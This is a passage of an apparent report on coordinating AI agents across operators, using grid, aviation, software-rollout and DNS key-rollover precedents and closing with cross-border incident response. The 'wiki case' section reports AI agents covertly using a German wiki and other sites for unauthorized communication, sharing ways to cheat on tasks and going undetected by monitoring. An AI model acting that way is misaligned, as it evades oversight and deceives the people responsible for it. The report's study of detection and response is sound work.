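FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from the grid technology forum of a German engineering association, counted about 315,000 installations to refit, all above 10 kilowatts and started up since September 2005. One option was to set different shut-off frequencies for different types of inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid. If 9 GW were spread evenly over ten settings, each step would remove 0.9 GW, well within the reserve. Another option was to reduce output gradually as the frequency rose, instead of shutting plants off at a single frequency. Under the German standard for new inverters, output falls by 4% for every 0.1 Hz above 50.2 Hz, so at 50.7 Hz a plant still supplies 80%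 of its power. FNN's options also set conditions for reconnecting, because plants that all reconnected at once could push the frequency up again.

The refit took years. According to ECOLEX's *System Stability Network Ordinance* (2012), an ordinance of July 2012 made local grid companies responsible for adjusting the inverters. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports that some 90,000 mid-sized plants were due to be refitted by May but ran late, because each job involved a grid company, an owner, an installer and a manufacturer. NS Energy reported that Italy and other countries were also preparing refits. After two German programmes, the consulting firm Ecofys found that some small plants in Germany and elsewhere in Europe still had settings that might be critical.

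The remedy seems to work. Since 2018, inverters across Europe have had to reduce their output gradually, and Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports cases where this has steadied the grid's frequency.

For the forwarders, expected delay is a better trigger than a closure notice, because a delay can have several thresholds while a terminal is either open or closed. Some forwarders could rebook when the expected delay passes 12 hours, others at 24 and the rest at 36. The first group will sometimes pay to move containers that would have been fine where they were, and the last will sometimes be left with the worst places, so the groups should rotate. The thresholds also have to be set before the strike. As with the solar owners, somebody has to contact each operator that runs its own copy, such as the Brazilian broker, and persuade it to change a setting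 that has never caused it trouble.

### Assigned roles

Spreading requests over time doesn't help if Port Klang has yard space for only 300 containers. Some forwarders then have to go elsewhere, and a list drawn up in advance can specify which ones. For example, forwarders with even registration numbers could try Port Klang first and those with odd numbers Tanjung Pelepas, with both ports accepting 50 rebookings a minute. Each port would then receive 300 requests, and spreading them over ten minutes would give an average of 30 a minute, which previously required a 20-minute window.

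Like the random delay, the role has to come from outside the model, for example from the number on a deployment's credential.

Fixed roles don't take the cargo into account. An even-numbered forwarder with frozen fish goes to Port Klang even if only Tanjung Pelepas has free power sockets for refrigerated containers. Allowing swaps would solve this but add messages at the worst moment. The list also needs second choices, spread as evenly as the first, or when one port closes its whole group will go to the same fallback. Someone must also update the list as forwarders join and leave. It is safer for the ports to write the list than the forwarders, because rivals that divide ports among themselves may run into competition law.

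### A rule for breaking ties

No list can anticipate every encounter. Two aircraft on a collision course have less than a minute to settle which will climb and which will descend, and they may belong to airlines that have never dealt with each other. Airliners carry a unit for this, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how it chooses:

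1. The unit projects both flight paths forward on the assumption that neither aircraft changes speed or direction.
2. If they will come too close too soon, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, allowing the pilot five seconds to react.
3. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft.
4. Within that direction, it picks the gentlest manoeuvre that keeps the required distance.

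The unit also radios its choice of direction to the other aircraft, whose unit must then choose the opposite direction. Occasionally both units choose the same direction at the same moment. Every aircraft has a unique numerical address, and the unit on the aircraft with the higher address then reverses its choice. The rule is arbitrary, but both units can apply it instantly and reach the same answer.

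Between 1970 and 2025, the risk of a mid-air collision between jet airliners fell nearly a hundredfold, to about one in 650 million flight hours, while traffic grew eightfold. TCAS accounts for only part of this drop, since air traffic control and training also improved over the same period.

The system depends on both crews following their units' advice. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Boeing was 25 to 50 feet lower, so the units advised it to descend and the Tupolev to climb, and did not need the address rule. The table follows the reconstruction in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators.

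| Time (UTC) | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Unit warns of traffic | Unit warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller in Zurich starts telling the crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | Unit advises "descend"; the pilot complies | Unit advises "climb"; the crew has just begun to descend |
| 21:35:03 | | Controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | Unit advises "increase descent" | |
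| 21:35:19 | Crew reports its descent by radio; the controller misses the message | |
| 21:35:24 | | Unit advises "increase climb" |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the unit was advising a climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller didn't know what the units had advised, because no automatic link sent this to the ground. The units could have swapped their climb and descend instructions, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Both were descending at nearly the same rate and never got that far apart.

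BFU also blamed the Zurich control centre, which had one controller working two stations that night. But it found a deeper fault in the rules, because international documents left pilots free to use their own judgement and the Tupolev's manual ranked a controller's instructions above the unit's. BFU concluded that the system makes sense only if all crews worldwide follow it. Pilots must now follow the unit even when a controller's instruction contradicts it, according to *ACAS*, a guide for controllers.

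Compliance is still incomplete. Learmount describes a later near miss in which a Boeing 767 crew climbed on a controller's instruction while an Airbus crew climbed on its unit's advice. The two aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found from radar recordings over Europe that crews often follow the advice incorrectly and that some aircraft operate with the unit out of service or limited to warnings.

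The tie-break by address can prevent aircraft from swapping directions when they need to. The *SIR Final Report* (2004) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic agency, examined a proposed fix that would let units swap directions in cases like Überlingen. The fix would have helped in only half of these cases, because the aircraft with the lower address controls the choice of direction. A later version of TCAS added logic for these cases.

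Forwarders competing for the last place at a port could use a similar rule, but a fixed order would be unfair. Climbing and descending are about equally inconvenient for two aircraft, whereas only one forwarder gets the place. If the lower credential number always won, the same companies would win for years. The port could instead combine each credential number with the number of the closure notice, compute a hash (a short code that looks random) and give the place to the forwarder with the lowest hash. Everyone can check the result, and the order changes with each notice. The port should allow one entry per verified company, or forwarders will register extra deployments to improve their odds.

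The forwarders also need a rule for when a human disagrees with an agent. Aviation could put the machine first because the unit recalculates every second, while the controller's radar picture may be several seconds old. A freight clerk has minutes to decide and may know something the agent doesn't. A reasonable rule would let the clerk stop an agent at any time, since a container, unlike an aircraft, can stop safely. It would not let the clerk send the container to a place that the port has given to someone else. The port's staff should see every assignment as the agents make it, whereas the controller in Zurich could not see the units' instructions.

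### A central quota

Port Klang could avoid most of this by rationing requests. At 09:00 it would give each deployment a numbered ticket for a particular minute, 50 to a minute. It would refuse requests that arrive early, so a forwarder would gain nothing by ignoring the queue. The last container would get its place within 12 minutes, and the average wait would be about six minutes instead of ten. The port could also put medicines first. If it had only 300 spaces, it could immediately turn away every forwarder after the 300th.

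The drawback is that everyone depends on the port's ticket service. All 600 deployments still contact it at 09:00, so it has to be much faster than the booking system behind it. Forwarders may ask for more tickets than they need, which the port can discourage by requiring a deposit. The port also gains the power to favour its largest customers, so small forwarders will want published rules and a way to complain. If the ticket service fails, the deployments need a fallback that works without a central service, and the 20-minute random delay would be enough.

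A quota at one port can also shift the rush to another. The 300 forwarders turned away from Port Klang may all try Tanjung Pelepas in the next second unless the two ports share their counts and issue tickets jointly.

### A mix of models

The remaining option is for operators to use different models, which makes the deployments less alike. Suppose half of the 600 forwarders switch to a model that picks Port Klang only half of the time. The port then receives 300 + 150 = 450 requests, a quarter fewer. Both models still react to the notice at once, so nine minutes' work arrives in the first minute. Mixing models is therefore a weak remedy for congestion, since a simple list of roles cuts the number to 300 and a random delay spreads the requests out.

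Using several models is also expensive. With one model, testers need to examine only how its copies behave with one another. With three models, there are six pairings to test, counting each model with itself, and if each model has two versions in service, there are 21. Updating one version means repeating six of those tests. Someone also has to maintain each version's instructions and tool connections. An individual forwarder has little reason to pay for this, since it would be giving up its preferred model mainly to benefit everyone else at the port.

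Aviation suggests that different systems can coexist if they use the same messages to settle a conflict. TCAS follows hand-written rules, and Katz and colleagues explain that even small changes to these rules require extensive analysis because the effects on collision risk are hard to predict. Its successor, ACAS X, bases its advice on the probabilities of what each aircraft may do next. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, says the two are fully interoperable and cites simulations in which ACAS X made near-collisions about 20% less likely. The agreed messages make this mixture safe, and they would be needed even if every aircraft carried the same unit.

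Mixing is more useful as a check on shared mistakes, which the other remedies don't address. Suppose the freight model misreads a notice closing one berth as closing the whole terminal. Random delays would make the departures more orderly, but all 600 containers would still leave for no reason. A port or a forwarder could have a second developer's model read each notice before anyone acts on it. If both models misread 5% of notices and their errors are as correlated as in Kohli's test, the second would repeat about 42% of the first one's mistakes. It would still catch more than half, and would require only one extra reading per notice.

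The random delay limits the effect of mistakes that both models miss. Two minutes into a 20-minute window, only about 60 of the 600 containers have moved. If a clerk at Port Klang phones Singapore and learns that the terminal is open, the port can stop accepting rebookings, and the other 540 or so containers stay where they are.

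## Updating or withdrawing the system across all operators

Random delays and a second reader can limit the harm when the freight model misreads a notice, but the errors will continue until every operator replaces the model. Suppose the developer fixes the misread dates on bills of lading in version 2. The forwarder, the port operator and the broker will probably get it at different times, and they have to keep moving containers in the meantime.

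### The steps from one version to the next

A change that affects several operators takes eight steps:

1. Inventory: each company lists every deployment that uses version 1, including test systems and retrained copies, and names someone who can change it.
2. Notice: the developer announces what will change, when version 2 becomes available and when version 1 will stop.
3. Compatibility test: each operator runs version 2 on its own past tasks, with its own instructions and tools, and then against partners' agents that still use version 1.
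4. Staged rollout: the operator moves a few instances to version 2 and adds more only if the results hold up.
5. Overlap: both versions stay available, and every company accepts messages from either.
6. Rollback: if version 2 misbehaves, the operator returns to version 1.
7. Point of no return: after a certain date or event, returning to version 1 becomes impossible or no longer undoes the harm.
8. Retirement: operators shut version 1 down, cancel the credentials that name it and keep its logs.

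If version 2 also changes the message format, the companies should make that change in a set order during the overlap. Suppose version 2 adds a time zone to every date. All three companies should first make their software accept dates with and without one. None of them should send the new form until all three have done this, and they should reject the old form last. If the port operator sent the new form before the broker's software could accept it, that software might reject a valid booking.

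An update often can't be fully undone even before version 1 stops. Once an instance running version 2 has filed a customs declaration in São Paulo, restoring version 1 doesn't withdraw it. The broker may therefore want a clerk to approve filings during the first days of a rollout, while letting version 2 answer routine questions unsupervised.

Who can carry out each step depends on the route.

| Step | Developer's own service | Cloud company | Downloaded weights, run locally |
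|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The developer, from its customer accounts | The host, for its own customers | Each operator, for itself; nobody has the whole list |
| Notice | The developer, to every customer | The developer tells the host, which tells its customers | The developer, publicly, to whoever is reading |
| Compatibility test | The operator, while both versions are on offer | The operator, while both versions are on offer | The operator, after repeating any training of its own |
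| Staged rollout | The developer across customers; the operator across its instances | The host across customers; the operator across its instances | The operator, across its own instances |
| Overlap | The developer decides how long it lasts | The host decides | The operator decides |
| Rollback | The operator until version 1 stops, then only the developer | The operator until version 1 stops, then only the host | The operator, if it kept the old file |
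| Point of no return | The developer's shutdown date, or an earlier commitment | The host's shutdown date, or an earlier commitment | Deletion of the old file, or an earlier commitment |
| Retirement | The developer, for everyone | The host, for its own customers | The operator alone |

### How many trial tasks are enough

Suppose version 2 reads dates correctly but has a new fault that spoils one task in 10,000. The chance that the fault appears at least once in n trial tasks is

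1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

A trial of 5,000 tasks has a 39% chance of revealing the fault, so it would probably miss it. With 30,000 tasks, the chance is 95%. As a rule of thumb, if a fault occurs on average once every N tasks, a trial needs 3N tasks to have a 95% chance of revealing it.

If each instance handles 200 tasks a day, the forwarder could move 20 of its 400 instances to version 2 and reach 30,000 tasks in seven and a half days. The broker has only 50 instances. Five of them would need 30 days to reach the same total, and the broker can't rely on the forwarder's result, because its retrained copy has different weights.

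Staging gives people more time to react, though it doesn't make the fault appear after fewer tasks. Suppose the forwarder needs a day to trace the fault and restore version 1. In that day, 400 instances would complete 80,000 tasks and spoil about eight of them. Twenty instances would complete 4,000, and the expected number of spoiled tasks would be 0.4.

The 95% also assumes that someone recognises the fault when it occurs. If the forwarder's checks catch only half of the spoiled tasks, it needs 60,000 tasks. The tasks also have to be varied, because the same weights tend to fail on the same documents. Running 3,000 documents ten times each is much less likely to reveal a fault than running 30,000 different ones. Some faults also take weeks to show. A wrong date may cause no trouble until the ship reaches Brazil, so the forwarder should compare the model's output with the documents rather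 than wait for complaints.

### CrowdStrike and the Airbus A320

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers worldwide. Its program, Falcon, monitors computers for intrusions and regularly receives small files that describe new threats. The faulty file made Falcon try to read a 21st piece of data when the program had supplied only 20, which crashed Windows. Falcon loads when a computer starts, so many machines crashed again at every restart.

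CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, Microsoft estimated, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. The withdrawal protected machines that had not yet received the file, but somebody had to start most of the others in a special mode and delete the file.

A trial on a handful of computers would have exposed this fault, since the file crashed nearly every Windows machine that loaded it with a current version of Falcon. CrowdStrike had checked the file with a validation program that also had a bug, then released it to everyone at once. Some customers had chosen to stay a version or two behind on Falcon itself, but that setting didn't apply to the threat files. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and gives customers some control over when they receive them. Operators of AI models should look for the same gap, because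 a forwarder that locks its model version on the developer's service may still receive changes to the filters, added instructions or serving software around the model.

The Airbus A320's software had a rare fault. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched downwards. It diverted to Tampa, and at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the aircraft's flight-control computers. On 28 November it alerted airlines, and the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, ordered them to fix each affected aircraft before it carried passengers again. Regulators elsewhere issued similar orders. The orders covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service.

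Most of these aircraft needed only the previous version of the software reinstalled, which took two or three hours. Airlines worked through their own fleets over a weekend, and by 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the repair. Some airlines were disrupted more than others. The Colombian airline Avianca had more than 70% of its fleet affected and stopped selling tickets for travel before 8 December.

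No reasonable trial would have caught the A320 fault, because airlines had flown the software on thousands of aircraft before one flight revealed it. The ability to return to the earlier software helped. Airbus knew which aircraft had the affected computer, an airline was responsible for each one, and regulators could ground them. The developer of the freight model has no list of downloaded copies, and no authority can order every operator to stop. Stopping aircraft is also safer than stopping freight agents. If the port operator switches its agents off, ships keep arriving, so it needs version 1 or a manual procedure ready in advance.

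### How long hosts keep an old version

The forwarder and the port operator can return to version 1 only while someone still hosts it. Under the policy it had published by late 2025, Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to a retired model fail. Microsoft promised 60 days' notice for the generally available models in its cloud catalogue. Amazon promised to keep a model on Bedrock for at least a year after launch and to give six months' notice before retiring it. Companies revise these terms, so operators are better off planning around the dates in their own contracts.

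Different notice periods can leave the freight companies with little time to test together. Suppose that on 1 March the developer releases version 2 and gives 60 days' notice that it will stop serving version 1 on 30 April. The port operator's cloud company adds version 2 on 1 April and keeps version 1 until 1 September. The port operator and the forwarder can both run either version only in April, so they should test every combination then. From May to August, the port operator can still go back to version 1 but the forwarder can't. The broker can keep version 1 indefinitely.

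An operator's model can also change on a date the operator didn't choose. Microsoft has let customers choose whether to have automatic upgrades. With them, the port's agents could start using version 2 before anyone there has tested it. Without them, the agents stop working on the day version 1 retires. The port operator can avoid both problems by moving its agents to version 2 some weeks before the deadline.

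In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed older models from its ChatGPT app on the same day. Many users objected to losing GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It could do this quickly because it was still serving GPT-4o to programmers. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore, in principle, restore a retired Claude model, but that model's former customers have no right to demand it.

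### What the internet's root key does

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, has twice had to replace a public key that independent operators worldwide store on their own machines. When someone types a web address, a server called a resolver finds the matching numeric address. Internet providers run many resolvers, and companies and individuals run others. Some resolvers check digital signatures to detect forged answers, under a system called DNSSEC. Each level of the naming system certifies the keys of the level below, so the root certifies the keys for Brazil's .br, and .br certifies those for the broker's own domain. The root has no level above it to certify its key, so every resolver that checks signatures has to store the root's public key.

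About 35% of internet users depend on such resolvers, according to *Rolling the root key* (2026) from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. If a resolver has the wrong root key, it can't confirm any answer, and its users effectively lose internet access.

ICANN can't install a new key on other people's resolvers, so it publishes the key in the root zone, the naming system's top-level file, signed with the old key. A resolver that updates automatically must keep seeing the new key, correctly signed, for at least 30 days before accepting it. The wait gives ICANN time to notice if someone steals the old key and uses it to announce a false successor. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, gives the timetable for the latest change in *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

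| Date | Change | Step in the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2025 | ICANN publishes the new key in the root zone | Notice, and the start of the overlap |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically begin accepting it | Overlap |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key starts signing and the old one stops | Switch |
| 11 January 2027 | ICANN is due to revoke the old key | Point of no return |
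| 22 March 2027 | ICANN is due to remove the old key from the root zone | Retirement |

After switching to the new key, ICANN could return to the old one until it was revoked, because resolvers still accepted it. ICANN could not stage the rollout because everyone uses the same root, so it had to estimate beforehand how many resolvers would fail.

### The postponement of 2017 and the change of 2018

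ICANN had planned the first replacement of the key for 11 October 2017. Some resolvers had a new feature that reported to the root servers which keys they accepted. According to *Root KSK roll delayed* (2017), a message to a mailing list for operators, about 12,000 internet addresses sent these reports in September, and about 5% of them listed only the old key. Two weeks before the planned date, ICANN (2017) postponed the change because a significant number of resolvers at internet providers and network operators were not ready.

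The reports were hard to interpret. According to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026), some listed keys the root had never used. Reports from the same address sometimes included the new key and then only the old one, perhaps because several resolvers shared that address. ICANN spent the extra year contacting operators who seemed unprepared and developers whose software lacked the new key.

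According to *Analyzing the KSK Roll* (Huston, 2018), the share of reports listing only the old key rose to 20% before it began falling in May 2018. It was 5% two days before ICANN made the change on 11 October 2018, and still 4% at the end of that month. By then, a resolver with only the old key would have been useless. Most of these reports must therefore have been wrong or have come from systems that hardly anyone relied on.

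Geoff Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, measured the effect on users with online advertisements that fetched tiny images from specially signed addresses about five million times a day. People whose resolvers had failed couldn't receive the advertisements, so they disappeared from the sample. Huston examined 233 networks with enough data and found 35 in which the number of users behind signature-checking resolvers had fallen by at least a third. Across those 35 networks, the total number of users seen fell by 46%, which corresponds to 0.2% to 0.3% of all internet users. At Eir, an Irish provider, advertisements fell to less than half their normal volume two days after the switch. The drop was delayed because resolvers can keep a saved copy of the old key list for 48 hours.

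ICANN's design team had recommended reversing the change if it was still harming at least 0.5% of users after 72 hours. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reports no failure that approached this threshold. Huston's estimate is about half the threshold, which is closer than that wording suggests. But his estimate covers only the first two days, before many networks had recovered, and he couldn't confirm that the key had caused every drop. Three networks appear to have recovered by turning off signature checks, and still had them off a week later.

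### The change of October 2026

ICANN meant to replace the key every three years, but the pandemic interrupted the in-person ceremonies where it creates new keys. It made a key in 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer of the devices protecting the key was about to stop supporting them. The next key, made in April 2024, entered the root zone in January 2025. Use of the new key rose sharply 30 days later, as expected under the observation rule. By July 2026 more than 95% of reporting resolvers accepted it, according to Wessels and Arends.

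Huston's user measurements gave a very different result. In April 2026, fewer than 20% of users behind signature-checking resolvers appeared to have one that accepted the new key. Many resolvers didn't support the test, but even among users whose resolvers seemed to support it, the share was slightly under half. When he added one more question to the test, the pass rate among all users behind signature-checking resolvers fell from 17% to 12%. Huston thought the original result improbable and concluded, "We just don't know."

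Nobody could count the unprepared resolvers because no resolver has to register or report. Old software is less likely to send reports or to have the new key, so the 95% figure for reporting resolvers might not hold for the rest. The reports also give a resolver at a large provider the same weight as one on a laptop. The advertisement test counts users, but it relies on an error message that makes a device try another resolver, so one user's result can combine answers from several resolvers. Queries also pass through chains of servers that leave no record of the route.

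ICANN went ahead with the key change on 11 October 2026. Four days later it announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two early faults. An administrator wrote that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older, with signature checks on, could no longer find signed domains, so email piled up. The owner of an ASUS router found that its built-in software had only the old key.

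Both problems involved software that had missed an update, and such software can remain in use for years. ICANN revoked the original key in 2019, but Wessels and Arends found it still stored on about 3.5% of reporting resolvers in July 2026.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A resolver with an outdated root key fails within about two days, so its operator soon has a reason to fix it. The broker's copy of version 1, however, will run for as long as the broker has a computer for it, without needing the developer's permission or sending the developer any data. A licence could require the broker to delete the file, but to enforce this the developer would have to find the broker and probably sue in Brazil.

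Deleting the public copy of a model achieves little once other people have downloaded it. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published the WizardLM-2 models and withdrew them about a day later because it had missed a required test for toxic output. Users had already copied the weights and put them back online, and commercial hosts kept offering one of the models.

The developer can still publish a notice. Hugging Face lets publishers require a name and email address before a download, which would give the developer a list of people to warn, though it would omit anyone who got the file from someone else. A useful notice would include a few sample bills of lading with the correct dates, so that operators can test their own copies for the fault. It could also describe a temporary fix outside the model, such as a short program that the broker could install the same afternoon to send the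 affected type of bill to a clerk.

Moving to version 2 takes the broker longer because of the retraining, but a shortcut may be possible if both versions have the same structure. The broker subtracts the original version 1 weights from its own retrained weights to isolate the changes its training made, then adds those changes to version 2. This works best when the two versions are similar. Nobody has tested the resulting model, so the broker still needs the compatibility test and a staged rollout.

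An operator that has missed several releases also needs to know which file is genuine. Huston suggested publishing the DNS root's keys as a chain, each signed by the one before, so that a machine with an old key could verify each key in turn until it reached the current one. A developer could publish its releases the same way.

If hosts stop offering a faulty model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, most of its operators will presumably lose access to it, because few can run it themselves. But a single host that refused to withdraw it could take on the other hosts' customers. Withdrawal by hosts also wouldn't stop operators from using a model small enough to run in their own offices.

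The broker's trading partners can put more pressure on it. The port operator could announce that from 1 September its agents will refuse documents from any agent whose identity credential names version 1. The broker would lose business until it updated, much as a resolver with an old key loses its service. This would work on companies that are merely slow, but a dishonest one could write "version 2" in its records, since its own software signs them. The port's refusal also wouldn't affect what the broker does for other customers.

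A rule based on version numbers would also turn away a broker that had kept version 1 but repaired the date fault with its own software. The port operator would do better to send each partner's agent a few bills of lading with known dates and accept the agents that read them correctly. It should change the samples often, because partners could store the answers. It should also let companies that fail send their papers to a clerk until they fix the fault.

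## Handling an incident that crosses operators and borders

Some faults will still appear only after operators start using a model. Suppose a shipping line changes the layout of its cargo notices, and the freight model starts reading a container's empty weight as its loaded weight. The forwarder's agent records the machine parts at 3,800 kilograms instead of 22,000. It sends this figure to the port's agent in Singapore, which plans the container's place on the next ship, and to the broker's agent in São Paulo, which copies it into a customs declaration. A heavy container placed on top of light ones can collapse the stack, so somebody has to catch the error before the ship sails.

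The forwarder can't fix this alone, because the port operator and the broker have already acted on the wrong weight.

### Why each operator sees only a small anomaly

At first, each company sees something minor. A crane in Singapore stops because a container is heavier than its recorded weight, a customs officer in Brazil queries one declaration, and the shipping line asks the forwarder to confirm a weight. Each is routine, so a clerk corrects the figure and moves on.

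A fault shared by many operators can be almost invisible to each of them even when it is obvious in their combined total. Suppose 100 forwarders use the model, each normally corrects four wrong weights a day, and the fault raises the average to five. A forwarder that investigates only when it sees ten or more in a day will have a false alarm about one day in 120, but it will investigate on only about 3% of the days when the fault is present. Across all 100 forwarders, the daily total rises from about 400 to 500. Chance typically moves that total by about √400 = 20, so the rise is five times the usual variation.

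This assumes that errors occur independently, but one confusing notice sent to everyone would also raise the total. Rival forwarders may not want to show each other their error counts, but they could report them to a neutral body that publishes only the sum.

### The 2026 wiki case

In May 2026, AI agents began using DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, some of which shared ways to cheat on tasks, according to Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The wiki's moderator started deleting the pages in June.

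Two outsiders uncovered the activity in late August, about three months after it began. Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. No monitoring system had caught it, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it some weeks before publication and kept it quiet.

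Von Arx and Byrd had only indirect evidence of who ran the agents. About half the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, server logs pointed to Microsoft data centres that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site afterwards. The first two clues were weak because anyone can choose a name or rent a Microsoft server. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI confirmed its role a day after the report.

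Investigators then searched other sites for the same traces. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, describe six efforts that matched identical strings of text, similar usernames and questions on the same obscure topics. The investigators all found more than ten further sites, with one counting 18 and Von Arx's group 23. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that one group of volunteers traced likely activity to at least 14 sites. Most held only a handful of posts, which a site's owner could easily mistake for spam. The volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company, though Axios does not give the exact number.

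A single developer ran the agents on the German wiki, so the case is evidence about detection but not about coordination between owners. That developer could search its records of what the agents had sent, whereas no company holds such records for every deployment of the freight model.

### Deciding whether the fault is local or shared

The wrong weight could have reached the three companies in several ways. The forwarder's agent might have made a mistake that the others copied, all three deployments might have misread the notice independently, or the shipping line might have printed the wrong number.

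A person should first read the original notice. If its figures are correct, each company gives the notice to its own deployment 20 times, with the tools disconnected so that nothing gets booked. Suppose the forwarder's deployment misreads it 18 times, the port operator's 17 times and the broker's once. Extra training on customs documents has apparently protected the broker's deployment from this error, so its false declaration probably came from the forwarder's message. But the port operator's deployment would have made the same mistake without the forwarder, and so would deployments of the same model at unconnected organisations.

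The companies should also try a second developer's model. If that fails too, the new layout may confuse any reader, and the shipping line is the best party to fix it.

If the mistake is local, the forwarder has to warn only the partners that received its figures. A shared mistake also affects operators that have never dealt with any of these companies.

### Warning other operators

Nobody has a list of operators such as the broker, so the forwarder should contact its partners and the developer directly, and the developer should alert the hosts and post a public notice. People should send the first warnings to other people, because an agent that misreads cargo notices may also misread a warning. If hidden instructions caused the incident, the compromised agents would also read any warning sent to them.

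The warning needs only a sample notice, a temporary fix, the model version, an incident number and a statement of how sure the sender is. It doesn't have to explain the cause. In the example with 100 forwarders, the fault produces about 100 extra wrong weights a day, so waiting six days for a full explanation would leave about 600 more to find.

A warning can also cause trouble by making everyone react at once. If it tells operators to switch off their agents, hundreds of freight forwarders may start telephoning the same port within minutes. Telling operators to send just one shipping line's notices to a clerk would do much less damage.

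The companies whose property the agents have affected also need to be told about the incident. Five days after the first report, Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Satter and Seetharaman that OpenAI had not contacted him. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said around that time that it was still notifying parties affected in less significant ways.

### Computer emergency response teams and FIRST

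Computer security teams have shared warnings across borders since the late 1980s. On 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began copying itself across the internet and reached an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the network. Researchers produced fixes within about a day, but many administrators couldn't receive them because they had disconnected their machines. The US Defense Department's research agency then funded the first computer emergency response team, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Governments, universities and companies elsewhere set up their own teams.

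Another self-copying program infected computers at NASA and other institutions in October 1989. The teams that responded had trouble working together because they differed in language, time zone and procedure. They founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1990, and by 2025 it had more than 800 member teams in over 100 countries.

FIRST builds trust mostly through personal acquaintance. Existing members must sponsor any team that wants to join, and a sponsor checks how the team works and protects information. Members get one another's emergency contacts and encryption keys, and their staff meet at conferences and training courses. FIRST can't order a member to fix anything, but a team that leaks a confidential warning may not receive the next one.

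Senders mark each warning with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains. The last column applies the 2022 version to the freight companies.

| Label | Whom the recipient may tell | What the freight companies might send |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Nobody else | The name of an employee whose login an intruder used |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in its own organisation who need to know | Log extracts that show customers' shipments |
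| AMBER | Those people, and clients who need to know | A hidden instruction that attackers could copy |
| GREEN | Its wider professional community, but not the public | An unconfirmed report of misread weights |
| CLEAR | Anyone | The sample notice and the temporary fix |

The labels rely on people's discretion. If agents handle the warnings, software outside the model should enforce the labels, as it should for shipment data.

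Disputes between governments can cut off teams that trust each other. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 after the United States restricted exports to it, and suspended all members from Russia and Belarus in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. A suspended team can still read CLEAR warnings, and other teams may deal with it directly if their own laws allow. But it no longer receives the early, confidential warnings, even though faulty and malicious software still crosses the border. If FIRST suspended the freight model's developer, the forwarder might learn of a fault only from the developer's public notice.

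In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations that states should not attack one another's emergency response teams or use their own teams for attacks. The rule is voluntary and doesn't oblige anyone to keep sharing warnings.

### Containing the fault

All three freight companies have to act, and they should begin with the narrowest measure that works, in this case sending the shipping line's notices to clerks. If they can't yet tell which notices are affected, they can let the agents keep reading notices but remove their permission to confirm a weight. Rolling the model back to an earlier version would probably not help, because the change was in the notices, not the model. If one company fails to respond, the others can stop accepting its agents' identity credentials.

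The wrong weights remain in the port's loading plan and the customs file even after the software is corrected. The port operator has to reweigh the affected containers and may have to move some, and the broker has to amend its declaration. The companies should then return work to the agents gradually, starting with notices that a clerk also reads.

Each company should save the evidence before changing anything. An instance's context may disappear when its task ends, so the company needs to save copies of the notice, the instructions, the model version and the tool calls. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, on serious incidents, similarly requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

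### Joining the companies' logs

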